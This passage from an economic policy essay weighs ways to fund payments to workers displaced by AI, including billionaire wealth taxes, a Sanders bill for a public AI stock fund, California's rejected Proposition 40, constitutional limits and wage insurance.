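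The payment could also shrink over time. Saez and Zucman expect billionaires' wealth to keep pace with the economy despite the tax, because the largest US fortunes grew by 6.5% a year after inflation between 1982 and 2025. But that figure covers whoever was richest each year, including newcomers such as founders of successful companies. If billionaires' wealth grew by only 4% a year before the tax, a 5% tax would shrink it by about 1.2% a year. After 15 years, the payment would be worth 17% less. A government may accept this if it wants to break up large fortunes, but it would need another source of money if it had promised a permanent income.

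### Half of the AI companies

On 18 June 2026, Sanders introduced a bill that would require companies with more than $200 million in annual AI sales to give half their stock to a public fund as a one-time tax. The fund could not sell the shares, but the government could spend 5% of their average market value each year, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth $7 trillion and pay every American about $1,000 a year, Fortune (2026) reports.

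If the money arrives, it would cover the cheques, since five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,030 per person. But the cheques would use nearly all of it, and Sanders also wants the fund to pay for education, healthcare and housing.

The money would come from dividends, but Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies make no profit yet. If the companies paid out 1% of their value instead of 5%, the payment would fall to about $206. The fund could hold trillions of dollars in shares and still have little to distribute, because it isn't allowed to sell them.

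A seven-member commission would also use the fund's votes to block decisions that hurt Americans, Newsday reports. Sanders has mentioned layoffs as an example. Blocking profitable automation would reduce the dividends that everyone receives, so the commission might have to choose between protecting jobs and maintaining the payment.

Roll Call considered the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. But President Trump has expressed interest in government stakes in AI companies, so public ownership has some support in both parties. A recurring tax on billionaires has no comparable support among Republicans in these reports.

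### California's vote

California came closest to adopting a tax on billionaires' wealth. Proposition 40, on the November 2026 ballot, would have taken 5% of the net worth of residents with more than $1 billion. A healthcare workers' union, SEIU-UHW, proposed it to replace lost federal healthcare funding, not to help people displaced by AI, and it included no cash payments. The union expected it to raise $100 billion, enough for a one-time payment of about $2,500 per Californian if the state had distributed the money.

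Voters rejected the measure by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to the count reported on 9 November in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked* (Hwang, 2026). They also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on people's financial assets. The ban covers business holdings and intellectual property (Yu, Hwang and Kuang, 2026, *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*), and only another popular vote can undo it (ABC News, 2026, *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*). California therefore can't fund a basic income by taxing shares in its AI companies unless voters undo the ban. The union plans to try again in 2028.

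The result doesn't show that voters oppose taxing the rich in general. On the same ballot, Californians extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000. Washington's voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million. Opponents of Proposition 40 outspent its supporters by about ten to one, and Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat, campaigned against it. The proposition was also for a one-time tax to fund healthcare, so the result is weak evidence of how people would vote on a yearly tax that paid them a regular income.

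### Valuing a company that nobody has sold

A government can look up the price of a listed share, but many AI fortunes consist of shares in private companies, which are harder to value. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company that investors recently valued at $100 billion. A 5% tax on this stake is $500 million. If the assessor deducts 30% from the stake's value because it is hard to sell, the tax is $350 million. If the company loses half its value the next year, the founder will have paid tax partly on wealth that has since disappeared.

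CalTax, an association that opposed Proposition 40, objected that owners would have had little time to value assets that nobody had ever traded. Saez and Zucman reply that a federal billionaire tax would have only about 1,000 payers, few enough for careful audits. According to Congress Docket, the Sanders bill would require the tax authority to audit at least half of them every year and would give it 1% of the revenue for enforcement. These rules would help find hidden assets, but auditors would still have to estimate what a private company is worth.

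Payment in shares, which Santens also suggests, would avoid the dispute over the price. Sanders's AI fund works this way, but it would require large technology companies to separate their AI business from everything else. A company that uses AI in its search engine, advertising and office software has no obvious way to do this.

### Whether the Constitution allows it

The US Constitution requires Congress to divide any "direct tax" among the states by population. The Sixteenth Amendment exempts taxes on income, but it is unclear whether a wealth tax counts as one. If the rule applied to a tax on billionaires' wealth, two states with equal populations would have to pay equal amounts. If billionaires owned $800 billion in one and $20 billion in the other, the rate in the second would have to be 40 times as high.

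Supporters argue that the Constitution's framers meant the rule to cover only taxes per head and on land, so it wouldn't apply to a general tax on wealth. The Supreme Court has not settled the question. In *Moore v. United States* (2024), it upheld a tax on the undistributed profits of foreign companies but explicitly declined to rule on taxes on wealth. Watson and Durante call the legal position perilous, which seems fair. A government that started paying a basic income before a ruling could lose the tax revenue and still owe the payments.

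This risk is lower for Amodei's options, because taxes on company profits and on gains from selling shares are established forms of income tax. It is higher for Altman's land tax, because land taxes are the clearest example of a direct tax after a tax per head.

A state doesn't have to divide its taxes by population, but they can face other legal problems. Proposition 40 applied to anyone who lived in California at the start of 2026, to stop people from leaving before the vote. The California Budget & Policy Center, a research group, expected a court challenge to this rule.

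### Billionaires who leave

Moving abroad would do little to help billionaires avoid the federal tax, because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live. They could renounce their citizenship, but the Sanders bill would then take 60% of their taxable wealth. Leaving California is much easier, so the risk that billionaires will leave is a stronger objection to a state tax.

Estimates of what California would have lost vary widely. In *Proposition 40*, the state's Legislative Analyst's Office predicted tens of billions of dollars in revenue and a possible loss of less than $1 billion a year in income tax. CalTax cites Walczak's estimate of a loss of $3.5 billion to $4.5 billion a year. In *California Billionaires*, Boll, Saez and Zucman (2026) expected about $100 billion in revenue and comparatively small losses.

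Even the losses in Walczak's estimate would have taken 22 to 28 years to offset the tax's revenue if it had raised $100 billion, but only 9 to 11 years if it had raised $40 billion. The disagreement over revenue is therefore as important as the one over emigration. A yearly tax would also give people a reason to leave every year, whereas people already liable for a one-time tax could not avoid it by leaving later.

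### If the job losses are temporary

People who lose work to AI may find other jobs within a few years, as many did after earlier waves of automation. A permanent payment to everyone would then be an expensive response, since most of the money would go to people who never lost a job. Amodei addresses this objection by treating income support as necessary only if demand for labour falls permanently.

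Nobody can tell at first whether a job loss is permanent. A government that waits for proof might leave people without support for years, but if it acts early, it might create a tax it doesn't need. A public fund that pays out a share of AI profits reduces this problem. If AI turns out less useful than expected, the fund pays little, but probably fewer workers lose their jobs too. The payments may still fall short of what people need, because AI could replace many workers while competition keeps profits low.

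### Wage insurance and retraining

Amodei also proposes wage insurance, which compensates people who have to take a lower-paid job. If someone loses a $60,000 job and finds another at $40,000, insurance that covers half the difference pays $10,000 a year. The $368.5 billion from the billionaire tax could pay for about 37 million such workers, more than a fifth of the US labour force. Paid equally to everyone, the same money would provide $1,084 per person.

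Wage insurance also encourages people to return to work, because they receive it only if they have a job. A US programme for workers hurt by foreign trade covered half the pay cut for people aged 50 and over, up to $10,000 in total over two years. *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (Hyman, Kovak and Leive, 2024) compared people just above and just below the minimum age. Those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in the long run, and the programme paid for itself.

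Those workers lost their jobs when other employers were still hiring. If AI lowered the demand for human labour everywhere, wage insurance would pay nothing to the people hurt most, who couldn't find a job at any wage. Employers might also offer lower wages if they knew the government would make up half the difference.

The value of retraining depends even more on what jobs remain. A programmer who spends two years training as an accountant gains little if AI can do the accounts by then. If thousands of others also retrain as accountants, they compete for the same openings and push down pay. A basic income would let people choose when and how to retrain, but the US trial gives little reason to expect this would lead to better jobs.

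Wage insurance and successful retraining would also reduce excess automation in the layoff model by Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas. Amodei's proposed tax incentives for employers who avoid layoffs would work more directly, by making it cheaper to keep a worker. But firms could collect them for workers they would have kept anyway, and the incentives would not help graduates who have not yet been hired.
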